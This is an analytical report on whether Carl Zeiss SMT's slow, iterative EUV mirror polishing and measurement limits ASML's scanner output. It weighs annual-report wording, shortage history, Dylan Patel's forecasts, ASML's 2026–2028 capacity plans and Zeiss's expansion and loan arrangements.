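# Carl Zeiss SMT's production capacity as a limit on EUV scanner output

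## How Zeiss makes EUV optics and why it takes so long

Carl Zeiss SMT, based in Oberkochen in southern Germany, is the semiconductor arm of the optics company Zeiss. It supplies the optics for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanners, machines that project the pattern of a chip onto a wafer, the thin disc of silicon that chipmakers later cut into chips. EUV scanners print the finest layers of the most advanced chips, including the processors that train and run AI models. Only ASML of the Netherlands builds these scanners, and it buys all their optics from Zeiss.

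ASML therefore cannot keep building more EUV scanners than Zeiss can equip. Whether Zeiss is limiting ASML's output now is disputed. ASML writes in its annual report that Zeiss's capacity limits the number of systems ASML can produce, while Zeiss said in August 2026 that it can meet demand.

### Why an EUV scanner needs mirrors

Lithography works much like a slide projector, except that it shrinks the picture. Light picks up the pattern of one chip layer from a plate (the mask), the optics reduce it, and a light-sensitive film on the wafer records it. A short formula, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the finest pattern that a scanner can print:

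smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics take in, and k₁ is a factor that depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25. Older deep ultraviolet scanners used wavelengths down to 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), while EUV scanners use 13.5 nanometres. *Status and outlook of EUV optics at ZEISS* (Kaumanns, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) gives an aperture of 0.33 and a k₁ of 0.32 for standard EUV scanners, known as Low-NA. Their resolution is therefore 0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 13 nanometres. Newer High-NA scanners have an aperture of 0.55 and reach about 8 nanometres.

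Air and glass both absorb light at EUV's short wavelength, according to Zeiss's *The light behind the digital age*, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and every optical element has to be a mirror. A bare polished surface reflects almost none of the EUV light that strikes it head-on, so ordinary mirrors don't work.

The mirrors reflect EUV light because of a coating of alternating molybdenum and silicon layers. Zeiss and the research literature agree on these materials, though accounts vary in the details. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova, 2026) gives 40 to 50 pairs of layers and a reflectivity of about 70%. Each pair reflects only a little light, but the reflections add up because they return in step. A pair is about 7 nanometres thick, roughly half a wavelength, so light reflected from one pair travels about one wavelength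 further than light from the pair above it. The technology journalist Paul van Gerven puts the record reflectivity at 70.3% and the theoretical maximum at 74%, which leaves little room for improvement.

### From the source to the wafer

A nozzle in ASML's EUV source fires about 60,000 tin droplets a second into a vacuum chamber, where a laser from the German company TRUMPF hits each one twice. The first pulse spreads the droplet out, and the second heats it into a plasma of around 220,000 °C, which emits EUV light. The collector, a large mirror shaped like the inside of a headlight, gathers this light and sends it on. Conditions in the source are harsh for a mirror because of tin debris and radiation. According to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, a source typically runs for well over a year before its collector needs to be swapped for a clean one.

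The light then enters the illuminator. Two of its mirrors are arrays of small facets, which spread the light evenly and set the angles at which it reaches the mask. The mask is also a mirror, with a patterned absorbing layer on top. The projection optics then direct the light from the mask to the wafer. In a Low-NA scanner, they shrink the pattern fourfold, onto a field of 26 by 33 millimetres.

How many mirrors is that? Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, counts four in the illuminator and six in the projection optics, and Es'kin and colleagues repeat the count. (Bits&Chips reports that Zeiss got the High-NA illuminator down to three.) The arithmetic is harsh. At 70% per mirror, the six projection mirrors alone pass

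0.70⁶ ≈ 12%

of the light that enters them. Over all ten mirrors the figure is 2.8%. Shintake assumes a more cautious 65% per mirror and gets

0.65¹⁰ ≈ 1.3%

The mask takes a further cut, which on Shintake's assumption leaves less than 1%.

Because the losses multiply, small differences in mirror quality matter. If each of ten mirrors reflected 68% instead of 67%, about 16% more light would reach the wafer. With less light, a scanner has to move the wafer more slowly (Laser Focus World, *Multilayer mirrors enable next-generation EUV lithography*), so it processes fewer wafers per hour.

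### Making one mirror

A mirror begins as a blank, the solid body that will carry the reflecting surface. Even at this stage, Zeiss works to accuracies ten to a hundred times finer than the width of a human hair. The next steps are grinding, polishing, ion beam figuring and coating, in that order (Gräupner, Kürz et al., 2021, *High NA EUV optics preparing lithography for the next big step*).

Most of the difficulty is in the middle steps of that list. Robots polish the surface towards its intended shape. An interferometer, which compares light reflected from the mirror with a reference beam, then maps the remaining errors. An ion beam, a stream of charged atoms, removes tiny amounts of material where the map shows a bump. Technicians then measure the mirror again and send it back for another round. *Optics for EUV Lithography*, a Zeiss slide deck (Migura, 2019), describes the process as "multiple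 iterative loops".

The loops end only when the mirror meets three tolerances at once. For the Low-NA optics of 2019, Migura limits the average error over the surface to 50 picometres (thousandths of a nanometre) for overall shape, 80 for medium-scale roughness and 100 for the finest roughness. Errors in shape blur the image, medium-scale roughness scatters stray light into it, and the finest roughness causes light to be lost. For comparison, a silicon atom is about 210 picometres across.

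Zeiss says that on a mirror the size of Germany, the largest bump would be 0.1 millimetres high. ASML uses the same comparison but says 1 millimetre. Zeiss's figure is consistent with Migura's numbers, since 50 picometres on a mirror 450 millimetres wide scales to just under 0.1 millimetres over Germany's 850 kilometres.

*Optics and Multilayer Coatings for EUVL Systems* (Soufli, Bajt and colleagues, 2008) partly explains why Zeiss can't simply polish faster. The chapter, from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in the United States, predates today's scanners but deals with the same physics. EUV mirrors are aspheres, meaning that their surfaces depart from the curve of a sphere. The polishing tool is much smaller than the mirror, so removing more material takes longer, which gives small fluctuations in the process more time to leave ripples. Steeper slopes require a finer tool action, which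 tends to roughen the surface at the medium scale that causes stray light, and smoothing works less well on a slope. Correcting the shape can therefore spoil the finish, which polishers must then repair without disturbing the shape.

Slopes also make measurement harder. An interferometer shows height as a pattern of stripes, and on a steep surface the stripes crowd together. Soufli and colleagues put the practical limit at about four camera pixels per stripe; with fewer, the instrument is not accurate enough for EUV surfaces. At the Oberkochen plant, the principle is that "you can only produce parts as precisely as you can measure them," because polishers cannot correct an error they cannot measure.

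Once the mirror has the right shape, Zeiss applies a coating that must preserve it. Migura gives 0.2% as the limit for variation in layer thickness. For a pair of layers 7 nanometres thick, that is 14 picometres, less than a tenth of the width of an atom. A separate instrument, a reflectometer, then measures how much EUV light the finished surface reflects. Zeiss needed a new reflectometer for the large High-NA mirrors, and *Past, Present and Future ZEISS EUV Optics* (Bihr, Gräupner and colleagues, 2022) reported that it was operational in June 2022.

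### From mirrors to an optical column

The finished mirrors go into the optical column, the assembled optical system that Zeiss delivers for one scanner. Zeiss assembles the column in cleanrooms with 3,500 particles per cubic metre of air, compared with 100 million in an ordinary room. In the High-NA sequence shown by Gräupner and colleagues, technicians glue each mirror into its mount, build the mount into a module with its own sensors and motors, and test how the module behaves in motion. They then fit the modules into a frame, align them and qualify the whole assembly. They also clean the parts and check for leaks between these stages, because the column has to work in a vacuum.

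Holding the mirrors still is nearly as hard as shaping them. Kaumanns and colleagues give a tilt tolerance of under 0.1 nanoradians for High-NA. A laser beam misaimed by 0.1 nanoradians would miss a target on the Moon by about 4 centimetres, which is the basis for Zeiss's claim that one of its mirrors could steer a beam onto a golf ball there.

### High-NA against Low-NA

The optics grow with the numerical aperture, because catching a wider cone of light takes bigger mirrors. The figures below come from Zeiss, including its press releases *High-NA-EUV* (2024) and *Extremely precise, extremely successful* (2025), and from Migura's slides.

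| | Low-NA | High-NA |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical aperture | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Finest lines in one exposure | about 13 nm | about 8 nm |
| Projection optics | about 20,000 parts, 2 tonnes | over 40,000 parts, about 12 tonnes |
| Illumination system | 15,000 parts, 1.5 tonnes | over 25,000 parts, over 6 tonnes |
| Area printed per exposure | 26 × 33 mm | 26 × 16.5 mm |

Zeiss describes the High-NA optics as about seven times larger "in volume and weight". The weights it gives add up to 3.5 tonnes for Low-NA and about 18 tonnes for High-NA, a factor of about five, so the factor of seven is probably more accurate for volume. The High-NA mirrors are about twice as large as Low-NA mirrors and ten times as heavy, at several hundred kilograms each. The largest are a metre across.

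With a wider cone, the light arriving at the mask would overlap with the light leaving it. Zeiss avoids this by shrinking the pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other, which narrows the cone at the mask but halves the area printed in each exposure. Zeiss also puts a hole through the last two mirrors. This keeps the angles of reflection within the range that the coating can handle, and Heil (2015) showed that it also lets more light through the optics.

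Mirrors this large also needed a new measuring method. Zeiss and ASML built a measuring machine with more than 100,000 parts, weighing over 150 tonnes, around a vacuum chamber of five by ten metres. Peter Kürz, who runs the High-NA business at Zeiss, said in an interview for World of Photonics' *Hitting a golf ball on the moon* that the vacuum is needed because moving air and sound vibrations would disturb the reading.

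### What sets the pace

In that interview, from 2020, Kürz said that one of the newest mirrors took more than a year to make. Zeiss's current High-NA page says the mirrors are machined "for months". The year may cover everything from blank to coated mirror, and Zeiss may also have become faster since 2020. The first columns took far longer. Migura reported in June 2019 that mirror production for High-NA had started. Three years later, Bihr and colleagues reported the first mirrors within final specification, and the first projection optics left Zeiss in July 2023. Those four years included building the measuring machines and learning the process, so they are of little use for estimating how long a column started today would take.

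The loop of polishing and measuring is most likely the slow part. It is the step for which Zeiss gives a duration in months, and nobody can fix its length in advance because the mirror repeats the loop until it passes. The work is also strictly sequential, since a mirror cannot be on two polishing machines at once and each correction has to wait for the last measurement. Floor space shortens none of these steps, as Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026) notes in its coverage of the new buildings at Oberkochen.

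More floor space can raise Zeiss's output by letting it work on more mirrors at once. A plant's yearly output is the number of mirrors in work divided by the time each one takes, in years. Zeiss's running total of Low-NA systems rose from over 180 in June 2022 to over 280 in June 2024, or about 50 a year. Each system has six projection mirrors, so that is about 300 mirrors a year. If each mirror took six months (an assumed figure, for illustration), Zeiss would have had about 150 in work at any moment. To double its output, it would have to make each mirror in three months or have 300 in work. A new hall helps only with the second, and only after Zeiss has filled it with polishing robots, ion beam machines and measuring chambers. The first additional mirror would come out a full production time after that.

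Zeiss also has to staff the hall. More than 2,700 people work in production at Oberkochen, and according to Zeiss, many decisions in atomic-precision work still depend on the experience of its opticians and technicians. Many of them have been with the company since their apprenticeship, when they learned to polish by hand before moving on to machines.

### One buyer, one supplier

ASML cannot avoid these constraints by switching suppliers. Tom's Hardware, drawing on ASML's annual report for 2025, describes Carl Zeiss SMT as its sole supplier of lenses, mirrors, illuminators and collectors, under an exclusive arrangement. Zeiss, in turn, makes its EUV systems only for ASML, which owns 24.9% of Carl Zeiss SMT. The partnership predates EUV, and all of ASML's lithography systems since the late 1980s have had Zeiss optics.

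Production is also concentrated geographically. According to Tom's Hardware, only two places in the world, Oberkochen and Wetzlar in Germany, can build the optical columns for ASML's scanners. But that claim covers ASML's lithography scanners in general, including the older deep ultraviolet machines, and Zeiss's page on the Oberkochen plant describes Wetzlar as a site for "other products" in the range. The EUV columns may therefore depend more on Oberkochen than on Wetzlar.

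## The case that Zeiss limits ASML's output

The best-known evidence for this view is ASML's own statement, in its 2025 annual report, that the number of lithography systems it can produce "is limited by the production capacity" of Carl Zeiss SMT. ASML adds that it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business if Zeiss ended the relationship or could not make optics for a prolonged period. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers but names only Zeiss in that passage.

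The sentence doesn't settle the dispute, despite its literal wording, because it comes from a list of risk factors, where a company warns investors about what could go wrong. ASML adds that describing a risk there doesn't indicate whether it has occurred. The sentence also covers all of ASML's lithography systems, including the older deep ultraviolet machines, so it is weak evidence about EUV in particular.

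### The same sentence in a slump

Almost the same words appear in ASML's *Annual Report 2009* (2010). In 2009, ASML's sales fell by 46%, it made an operating loss of €165 million, and it sold 70 systems, compared with 260 two years earlier. Zeiss had supplied optics for far more systems in 2007, so its capacity can hardly have limited ASML to 70. Orders had begun to recover by the end of 2009, but the backlog of 69 systems was still less than half the 2006 figure.

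The wording has changed a little over the years:

| Annual report for | ASML's output and Zeiss's capacity | ASML's market at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | "is limited by" | Slump, with sales down 46% |
| 2022 | "may be limited by" | Boom, with orders of €30.7 billion against sales of €21.2 billion |
| 2024 | "is limited by" | ASML warns that demand may not fill its enlarged capacity |
| 2025 | "is limited by" | Sales up 15.6%, with AI demand spreading late in the year |

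The sentence is better read as a description of ASML's lasting dependence on Zeiss than as a report on current supply. The 2022 version is the mildest, even though customers ordered far more that year than ASML could deliver. Zeiss's capacity is always a ceiling on ASML's output, even in a year like 2009, when ASML produced far less than that ceiling allowed.

### Two earlier shortages

Showing that Zeiss has actually held ASML back requires evidence from particular years. EUV scanners first ran short in the late 2010s. According to *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* (van Gerven, 2026), chipmakers ordered more scanners than capacity allowed once EUV was ready for mass production, and Zeiss was a bottleneck. This is plausible given how slowly Zeiss makes mirrors, but van Gerven is writing years later and gives no figures for orders or deliveries. The light source may also have limited output,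 since ASML said in its 2009 report that it expected EUV's success to depend particularly on it.

There is more evidence from the chip boom of 2021 and 2022, when demand clearly exceeded ASML's capacity. ASML sold 42 EUV systems in 2021 and reported in its results for that year "higher demand for our systems than our production capacity can accommodate". Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told the Financial Times in 2022 that ASML would have to increase its yearly deliveries by about 50% to keep up.

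In that interview, which Tom's Hardware's *Litho Machine Maker Could Be Major Chip Bottleneck Until 2024* summarises, Wennink also called Zeiss's lenses the most complex piece of engineering in an ASML machine. He said Zeiss would have to extend its clean rooms and hire specialists to make more of them, and that a lens could still take up to 12 months to produce. However, he was talking about ASML's machines in general, and he described Zeiss as one of about 200 critical suppliers that all had to grow.

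In ASML's *Annual Report 2022*, Wennink wrote that partners such as Zeiss were adding capacity and doing everything they could to "free the logjam in the supply chain". This is better evidence than the risk section because it describes what was happening that year, but it doesn't single out optics. ASML says it started assembling some systems late because of delays and shortages across its supply chain, and it doesn't name a supplier. Some suppliers were short of chips and materials, and a fire at ASML's own Berlin factory required a major recovery effort.

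ASML also shipped more systems that year by skipping some tests in its own factory and doing the final ones at the customer's site. It counts such a "fast shipment" as a sale only once the customer has formally accepted the machine, and it estimated that this moved around €3.1 billion of sales from 2022 into 2023.

If optics had been the only thing in short supply, this would have raised shipments only once. Scanners already in the factory would have left sooner, and ASML would then have gone back to shipping at the rate at which Zeiss delivered optical columns. A lasting increase would mean that ASML's own testing had also limited output. A single year's figures aren't enough to distinguish a one-time gain from a lasting one.

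### The slack years and the target of 90 scanners

Supply stayed tight for a while after the boom. ASML again reported late starts on assembly in its *Annual Report 2023* and warned that it might be unable to meet full demand "for a few years". A year later, in its *2024 Strategic report section*, it warned that demand might be too low to make full use of the capacity it and its suppliers had added.

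ASML's unit sales also fell, from 449 lithography systems in 2023 to 418 in 2024 and 327 in 2025. Zeiss had supplied optics for many more systems in 2023 than ASML sold in 2025, so its total capacity was not the limit by then. This is weaker evidence about EUV, because Zeiss can't readily turn spare capacity for deep ultraviolet lenses into capacity for EUV mirrors.

For EUV, people who see Zeiss as the limit can point to a missed target. In its 2022 report, ASML planned to raise its capacity to 90 Low-NA scanners a year by 2025 or 2026, and to 20 High-NA scanners by 2027 or 2028. In 2025 it booked 48 EUV scanners as sales. That is close to Zeiss's output between 2022 and 2024, when it made optics for about 50 Low-NA scanners a year. But ASML is the only customer for these optics, so Zeiss has no reason to make many more than ASML orders. The two figures would be just as close if chipmakers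 had wanted fewer scanners.

The gap between 90 and 48 may have other causes. The target of 90 was for capacity, and ASML could have reached it but built fewer scanners because it had fewer orders. ASML writes in its 2025 report that some customers had reduced their capital spending and scaled back their plans for new capacity. Its backlog at the end of that year was €38.8 billion, more than a year's sales, but customers order well ahead of delivery. Fast shipments can also push sales into a later year.

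Each scanner also does more work than it used to. The standard model in 2022 exposed 160 wafers an hour, and its successor exposes 230. If all 48 scanners sold in 2025 had been the newer model, they would have matched

48 × 230 / 160 = 69

of the older one. A chipmaker with a fixed number of wafers to expose therefore needed fewer scanners in 2025 than it would have expected in 2022.

### Patel's argument about suppliers

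The target is a fairer test for 2026, when demand is strong again. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview, that ASML can now build about 70 EUV scanners a year. That is still well short of the target of 90. But the gap may have little to do with how fast Zeiss can make mirrors, because ASML and its suppliers may have deliberately slowed their expansion when orders weakened.

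Patel expects ASML to reach 80 scanners in 2027 and only a little over 100 by 2030, even if its suppliers expand very aggressively. He bases this partly on Zeiss's production, which he describes as close to artisanal. Zeiss makes only about a thousand EUV mirrors a year, enough for 60 scanners with 18 mirrors each. He thinks it probably has fewer than a thousand people on this work, all so specialised that it can't train replacements or additions quickly.

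He also thinks Zeiss has been preparing for too little demand. In his account, AI companies' forecasts shrink as they pass down the supply chain. OpenAI and Anthropic know how much computing power they need, Nvidia plans for somewhat less, and the companies further down plan for less again, in some cases half. These suppliers have lived through booms and busts, so they distrust large forecasts. By the time they are convinced, they have lost time they needed to expand.

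Some of Patel's details are unreliable. He was speaking from memory, and he gave 18 mirrors per scanner, while Shintake counts ten. With ten, Zeiss would make about 600 mirrors a year for 60 scanners, which strengthens his point that volumes are small. His headcount is a guess, and it is low if most of the 2,700 production staff at Oberkochen work on EUV.

Zeiss began new buildings in 2022, the same year Wennink described it as busy adding capacity, so Patel's claim that it has "not tried to expand" is wrong as stated. He seems to mean that Zeiss has not tried to expand enough, because he goes on to describe suppliers who regard growth from 60 scanners a year to 100 as a lot, when he thinks the world needs a couple of hundred. That claim is more convincing, since Zeiss presumably planned around ASML's forecasts, and ASML was warning of overcapacity in its report for 2024. Building for 200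 scanners a year at that point would have meant going against the judgement of its only customer.

Patel expects the shortage to reach ASML in 2028 or 2029, and even he doesn't argue that Zeiss is limiting AI computing power today. He regards optics as one of several scanner parts that are hard to make in larger numbers.

### ASML's warning of October 2026

ASML has since confirmed part of this forecast. On 14 October 2026 it reported record quarterly sales of €11.7 billion and said its planned production capacity would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028 (Nordqvist, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, 2026). It is looking for ways to expand beyond the increases it had already announced (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Customers are eager to secure orders as far ahead as 2030 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter,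 vows to expand capacity*, 2026), and Euronews links the demand to AI (*ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up*, 2026).

If customers' forecasts hold, supply rather than demand will limit ASML's output in 2027 and 2028. The warning is not evidence that optics will be the limit, because planned production capacity is a figure for the whole chain of suppliers and factories and does not show which part of the chain has the least capacity.

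ASML had sounded more confident in a July video about its second-quarter results, where it credited "the strength of our supply chain" for its ability to respond to demand (ASML, 2026). Neither the video nor the annual report establishes whether Zeiss limits ASML's output, because companies use results videos to reassure investors and risk sections to warn them, not to give a careful account of which part is scarce.

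ASML's next decisions may show more clearly whether Zeiss limits its output. If a mirror takes up to a year to make, many of the optics that Zeiss starts in early 2027 will not reach a working scanner until 2028. If ASML still raises its output for 2027, the extra optics must already have been finished or in production, and some other part must have been limiting the plan.

### Other parts that could be the limit

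Patel lists four major components of an EUV scanner: the light source, the stage that carries the mask, the stage that carries the wafer, and the optics. Each has a complicated supply chain, and expanding its production would take a long time. The two stages, for example, accelerate in opposite directions at around nine g, by his figures, and have to stay aligned to within about a nanometre.

In its 2009 report, ASML warned that EUV light sources were available from "only a very limited number of suppliers". Its subsidiary Cymer now makes them in San Diego, so ASML can decide how much to invest there. It has less control over TRUMPF's lasers. A shortage of lasers would stop scanner production as surely as a shortage of mirrors, but ASML does not name TRUMPF where it warns about Zeiss.

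ASML's own factories could also limit output. In its report for 2025, ASML lists the difficulties of raising output: suppliers have to be able to invest, new production space and equipment take time to build, permits can arrive late, and staff are hard to hire and keep. It writes that engineers with the right skills are scarce and generally can't be found in other industries.

Several of these difficulties also affect Zeiss, so they are not always rival explanations. For instance, if Zeiss has too few opticians, the shortage of staff leads to a shortage of optics.

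Testing looks easier to speed up than mirror polishing. ASML sped it up in 2022 by moving some of it to customers' sites, and van Gerven reports that the company is cutting lead times again with revised testing protocols. Zeiss has no comparable shortcut, since it can't polish mirrors at the customer's site.

It is also possible that no single part limits ASML's output this year. ASML expands its supply chain as a whole, and if every supplier is preparing for 80 scanners, 20 additional optical columns would be unusable without 20 more light sources and sets of stages. Over several years, the part whose production takes longest to expand limits growth. Optics are a strong candidate, because mirrors are slow to make and specialists are slow to train. Zeiss is therefore more likely to limit how fast ASML can grow over the rest of the decade than how many scanners it ships in 2026.

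## The case that Zeiss can keep up with demand

Zeiss does not expect to limit ASML's output. Frank Rohmund, the head of Carl Zeiss SMT, told Bloomberg in August 2026 that he was confident the company could meet strong demand for its products, according to Nieuws.nl's *Zeiss kan vraag aan* (2026). Zeiss had just expanded its headquarters in Oberkochen, was building a factory at another site and could grow further if needed.

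ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had made a similar promise to shareholders in April. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*, quotes him as saying that becoming the chip industry's bottleneck was "something we'll avoid by all possible means".

Neither man is reported to have given a number of optical columns. The best argument for their view is that ASML and its suppliers began preparing for this boom during the last one. Van Gerven writes that ASML could meet only about half of demand at the height of the pandemic boom. It responded with an expansion that it could activate when orders returned. ASML's plan for about 85 Low-NA scanners in 2027 is still below its 2022 target of 90. If Zeiss built most of what the old target required, it can meet the 2027 plan largely with machines it already has.

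ASML's output is also rising quickly. It sold 44 Low-NA scanners in 2025 and, in July 2026, expected to ship about 65 that year, according to the transcript in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). That would be an increase of almost 50%, and each scanner needs optics from Zeiss.

### What Zeiss is building

In a press release of 24 July, ZEISS SMT (2026) described building work at four German sites:

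| Site | Addition | Purpose | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oberkochen | About 25,000 m² | Production and related work | Offices in use, other buildings to follow in stages |
| Wetzlar | A "multifunctional" factory | To complement the existing site | Under construction |
| Rossdorf | 300 m² of clean room | Research and development | Finished in autumn 2025 |
| Jena | A new high-tech site | Includes space for the photomask equipment business | Work continuing |

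Zeiss broke ground on an expansion at Oberkochen, the most important site for EUV, in May 2022, and the first staff moved into a new office building there in July 2026. Zeiss plans to open a staff restaurant next. The offices don't directly add mirror production, but moving staff into them may free rooms in older buildings for it. That would fit Nieuws.nl's report that Zeiss expanded the headquarters partly to make better use of its space.

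The other three sites probably add less. Wetzlar may mainly serve older lithography systems and other products. The Rossdorf clean room is small and belongs to a research site. The business that will move into the Jena site makes equipment for producing and repairing masks. Chipmakers need that equipment, but it doesn't go into a scanner.

Even at Oberkochen, some of the new space may contribute little to ASML's current plans. ZEISS SMT names High-NA optics as one focus of the investment, while the increases ASML has announced for 2027 and 2028 are for Low-NA scanners and older immersion machines. A hall equipped for the larger High-NA mirrors could not easily make Low-NA mirrors.

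Zeiss has not published how many optical columns the expansion will add. Without that figure, or at least a breakdown of the floor space by product, nobody outside the two companies can estimate how many scanners the additional 25,000 square metres will support.

### How ASML shares the cost

ASML is paying for part of Zeiss's growth. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML's purchases from Carl Zeiss SMT rose from €3.33 billion in 2023 to €3.95 billion in 2024 and €4.41 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is equivalent to about 87% of Zeiss SMT's €5.06 billion in sales for the financial year that ended that September.

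ASML's purchases from Zeiss rose by 32% between 2023 and 2025, but this does not prove that Zeiss is making more EUV optics. ASML's sales of Low-NA scanners fell from 53 to 44 over the same period. The purchases also include deep ultraviolet lenses and High-NA optics, and newer models may cost more.

The loans are more informative about future capacity. ASML had lent Zeiss SMT €1.91 billion by the end of 2025, up from €1.44 billion a year earlier. It had also paid €1.19 billion in advance to secure deliveries of optical columns. These advances were down from €1.42 billion, but the portion ASML expected to use for deliveries more than a year away had risen from €600 million to €868 million.

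In May 2025, the companies revised their agreement and made the loans for capital spending interest-free. Zeiss will repay them over seven or 15 years, in quarterly instalments that vary with its revenue.

Zeiss wants ASML to share the risk because it can't sell EUV optics to anyone else. If Zeiss installs enough machines to make 110 columns a year and ASML orders 60, the machines for the other 50 stand idle. ASML has more to lose from a shortage, since each missing column costs it the sale of a scanner, which sold for about €237 million on average in 2025.

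A simple example, with invented figures, shows why Zeiss would build too little if it had to bear the whole risk. Suppose that expanding costs Zeiss €30 million and earns it €50 million if demand is strong, but nothing if demand is weak. With even odds, Zeiss can expect €25 million, so it doesn't expand. If strong demand would also earn ASML €100 million from the additional scanners, the two companies together can expect

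0.5 × (€50 million + €100 million) = €75 million

for the same €30 million. Expanding is now clearly worthwhile, but Zeiss will do it only if ASML takes on some of the cost.

Linking the loan instalments to revenue probably matters more than charging no interest. At 3.5%, the rate on a bond that ASML issued in 2023, interest on the full €1.91 billion would be about €67 million a year. Zeiss SMT earned about €1.3 billion in 2025 and could afford that. The link to revenue means Zeiss would presumably repay less in a slump, when its new machines would be underused. It still has to repay the loans eventually, so it keeps part of the risk.

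Zeiss SMT's long-term assets, which include buildings and machines, grew from €1.9 billion to €3.1 billion in one year, though these figures don't show how much of the investment went into Low-NA optics.

### ASML's plan for 2026 to 2028

Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said on the July call that ASML would raise its Low-NA capacity by about 30% in 2027 and was investigating a further 30% for 2028. The table shows what this would require from Zeiss, given six projection mirrors per scanner and assuming six months of work on each mirror.

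| Year | Low-NA scanners | Status in July 2026 | Projection mirrors | Mirrors in work at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | Sold | 264 | 132 |
| 2026 | About 65 | Expected shipments | 390 | 195 |
| 2027 | About 85 | Planned | 510 | 255 |
| 2028 | About 110 | Under investigation | 660 | 330 |

Between 2026 and 2028, Zeiss would have to increase its deliveries by about 70%. It would also have to supply illuminators and collectors for the same scanners, and any High-NA optics would be additional.

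The call also showed that ASML was preparing for 110 scanners before it had orders for all of them, because customers' forecasts were so strong. If ASML passes these forecasts on to Zeiss in full, less information about demand is lost along the supply chain than Patel fears.

The scanners are also getting faster. Dassen said that 30% more scanners in 2027 would provide about 45% more wafer capacity, because ASML would no longer be shipping its slower D model. Each set of optics would therefore provide more wafer capacity.

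Analysts welcomed the plan. Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* quotes one, Marc Hesselink, on "easing lithography constraints". Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* judges the 2028 expansion very likely to go ahead because ASML has already received large orders. But chipmakers' demand for scanners isn't evidence that Zeiss can make the optics in time.

### Why a faster build does not make more mirrors

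ASML says it can reach 110 scanners a year without new clean rooms. Dassen told reporters that it was cutting the time needed to build a scanner from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, according to Tom's Hardware. This frees space because each scanner occupies its place in the factory for less time:

scanners being built at once = scanners per year × weeks per scanner / 52

At 65 scanners a year and 22 weeks each, ASML has about 28 under construction at any moment. If each took 15 or 16 weeks, it could build 89 to 95 a year in the same floor space, which is enough for the 2027 plan. To reach 110, ASML would have to cut the build time to about 13 weeks or fit more scanners into its existing clean rooms.

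None of this speeds up Zeiss, which has to polish and measure the mirrors before ASML can install them. If Zeiss kept delivering 65 columns a year, ASML would finish each scanner sooner and then wait for the next column. ASML would get a one-time gain of at most about eight scanners as the number under construction fell from 28 to about 20. Output would then return to 65 a year.

The shorter build time is still indirect evidence for the optimistic view. ASML knows Zeiss's delivery schedule and would have little reason to free up so much factory space if it didn't expect more columns to fill it.

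### How much of the increase has Zeiss already delivered?

The rise from 44 scanners to about 65 is the best evidence that Zeiss can keep up, but some of it may have come from stock. ASML sold only 42 Low-NA scanners in 2024 and 44 in 2025. If Zeiss had kept up its earlier pace of about 50 sets of optics a year, 14 would have been left over by the start of 2026:

(50 − 42) + (50 − 44) = 14

ASML could then have shipped 65 scanners in 2026 with only 51 new sets, and Zeiss would hardly have had to raise production. Alternatively, Zeiss may have slowed production when orders weakened and then increased it sharply. The sales figures fit both accounts.

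Dassen's remarks about the D model suggest that there was at least some stock of optics. The automated transcript is garbled here, but he appears to say that the D model uses its own type of Zeiss optics and that ASML would use up the last of them in 2026.

His figures also give a rough idea of how many D models ASML is shipping. If 30% more scanners provide 45% more wafer capacity, the average scanner shipped in 2027 will be about 12% faster than in 2026. The D model exposes 160 wafers an hour and its successor, the E model, 230. If ASML ships only E models in 2027, that difference implies that about a third of its 2026 shipments, or 22 scanners, are D models. The true number is probably lower, because ASML also plans to ship a newer F model in 2027, which is presumably faster.

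On that estimate, ASML needs at least 43 sets of the newer optics in 2026 and about 85 in 2027, so Zeiss may have to almost double its deliveries of them within a year. This is easier than doubling its whole production, because Zeiss can move people and machines over from the older type, but it is a much steeper increase than the headline figure of 30%.

The 2027 plan tests Zeiss's capacity better, because stock can't cover it for long. ASML plans to ship about 150 Low-NA scanners over 2026 and 2027. Even with 14 sets of optics in reserve, Zeiss would have to make 136 in time, or 68 a year, which is over a third more than its earlier pace.

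Much of this work should already be under way. If a mirror takes a year to make, Zeiss must have started nearly all the mirrors for 2027 by now. If it takes six months, Zeiss can still start those for scanners that ship late that year. ASML could therefore base its figure of 85 partly on optics in production, which would make it more reliable than the 110 for 2028.

### Demand from ASML and demand from chipmakers

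Rohmund's statement can be true even if chipmakers can't get all the scanners they want. Zeiss has to meet ASML's orders rather than chipmakers' demand, and ASML sets those orders with its suppliers' capacity in mind. Dassen described the 85 scanners for 2027 as a balance between what customers were asking for and what ASML was asking of itself and its supply chain. Zeiss could deliver every column in that plan on time even if its capacity had kept the plan from being larger.

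Demand has also grown since he spoke. In July, Fouquet said that ASML had the capacity to meet demand but that customers were still revising their forecasts. By October, ASML expected its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) quotes Fouquet as saying, "We have to do more," and Evertiq reports that the company was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30% increase.

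Rohmund may therefore have been right about the demand he could see in August. Zeiss's claim that it can expand further if needed now matters more, but the claim includes no figure or date.

### Output before 2030

At Oberkochen, Zeiss moved into the first building 50 months after breaking ground. If it broke ground on another site in December 2026 and built at the same pace, the first staff would move in around February 2031. Zeiss would then have to equip the production halls and wait up to a year for the first mirrors, so a new site of this kind would not increase scanner output before 2030.

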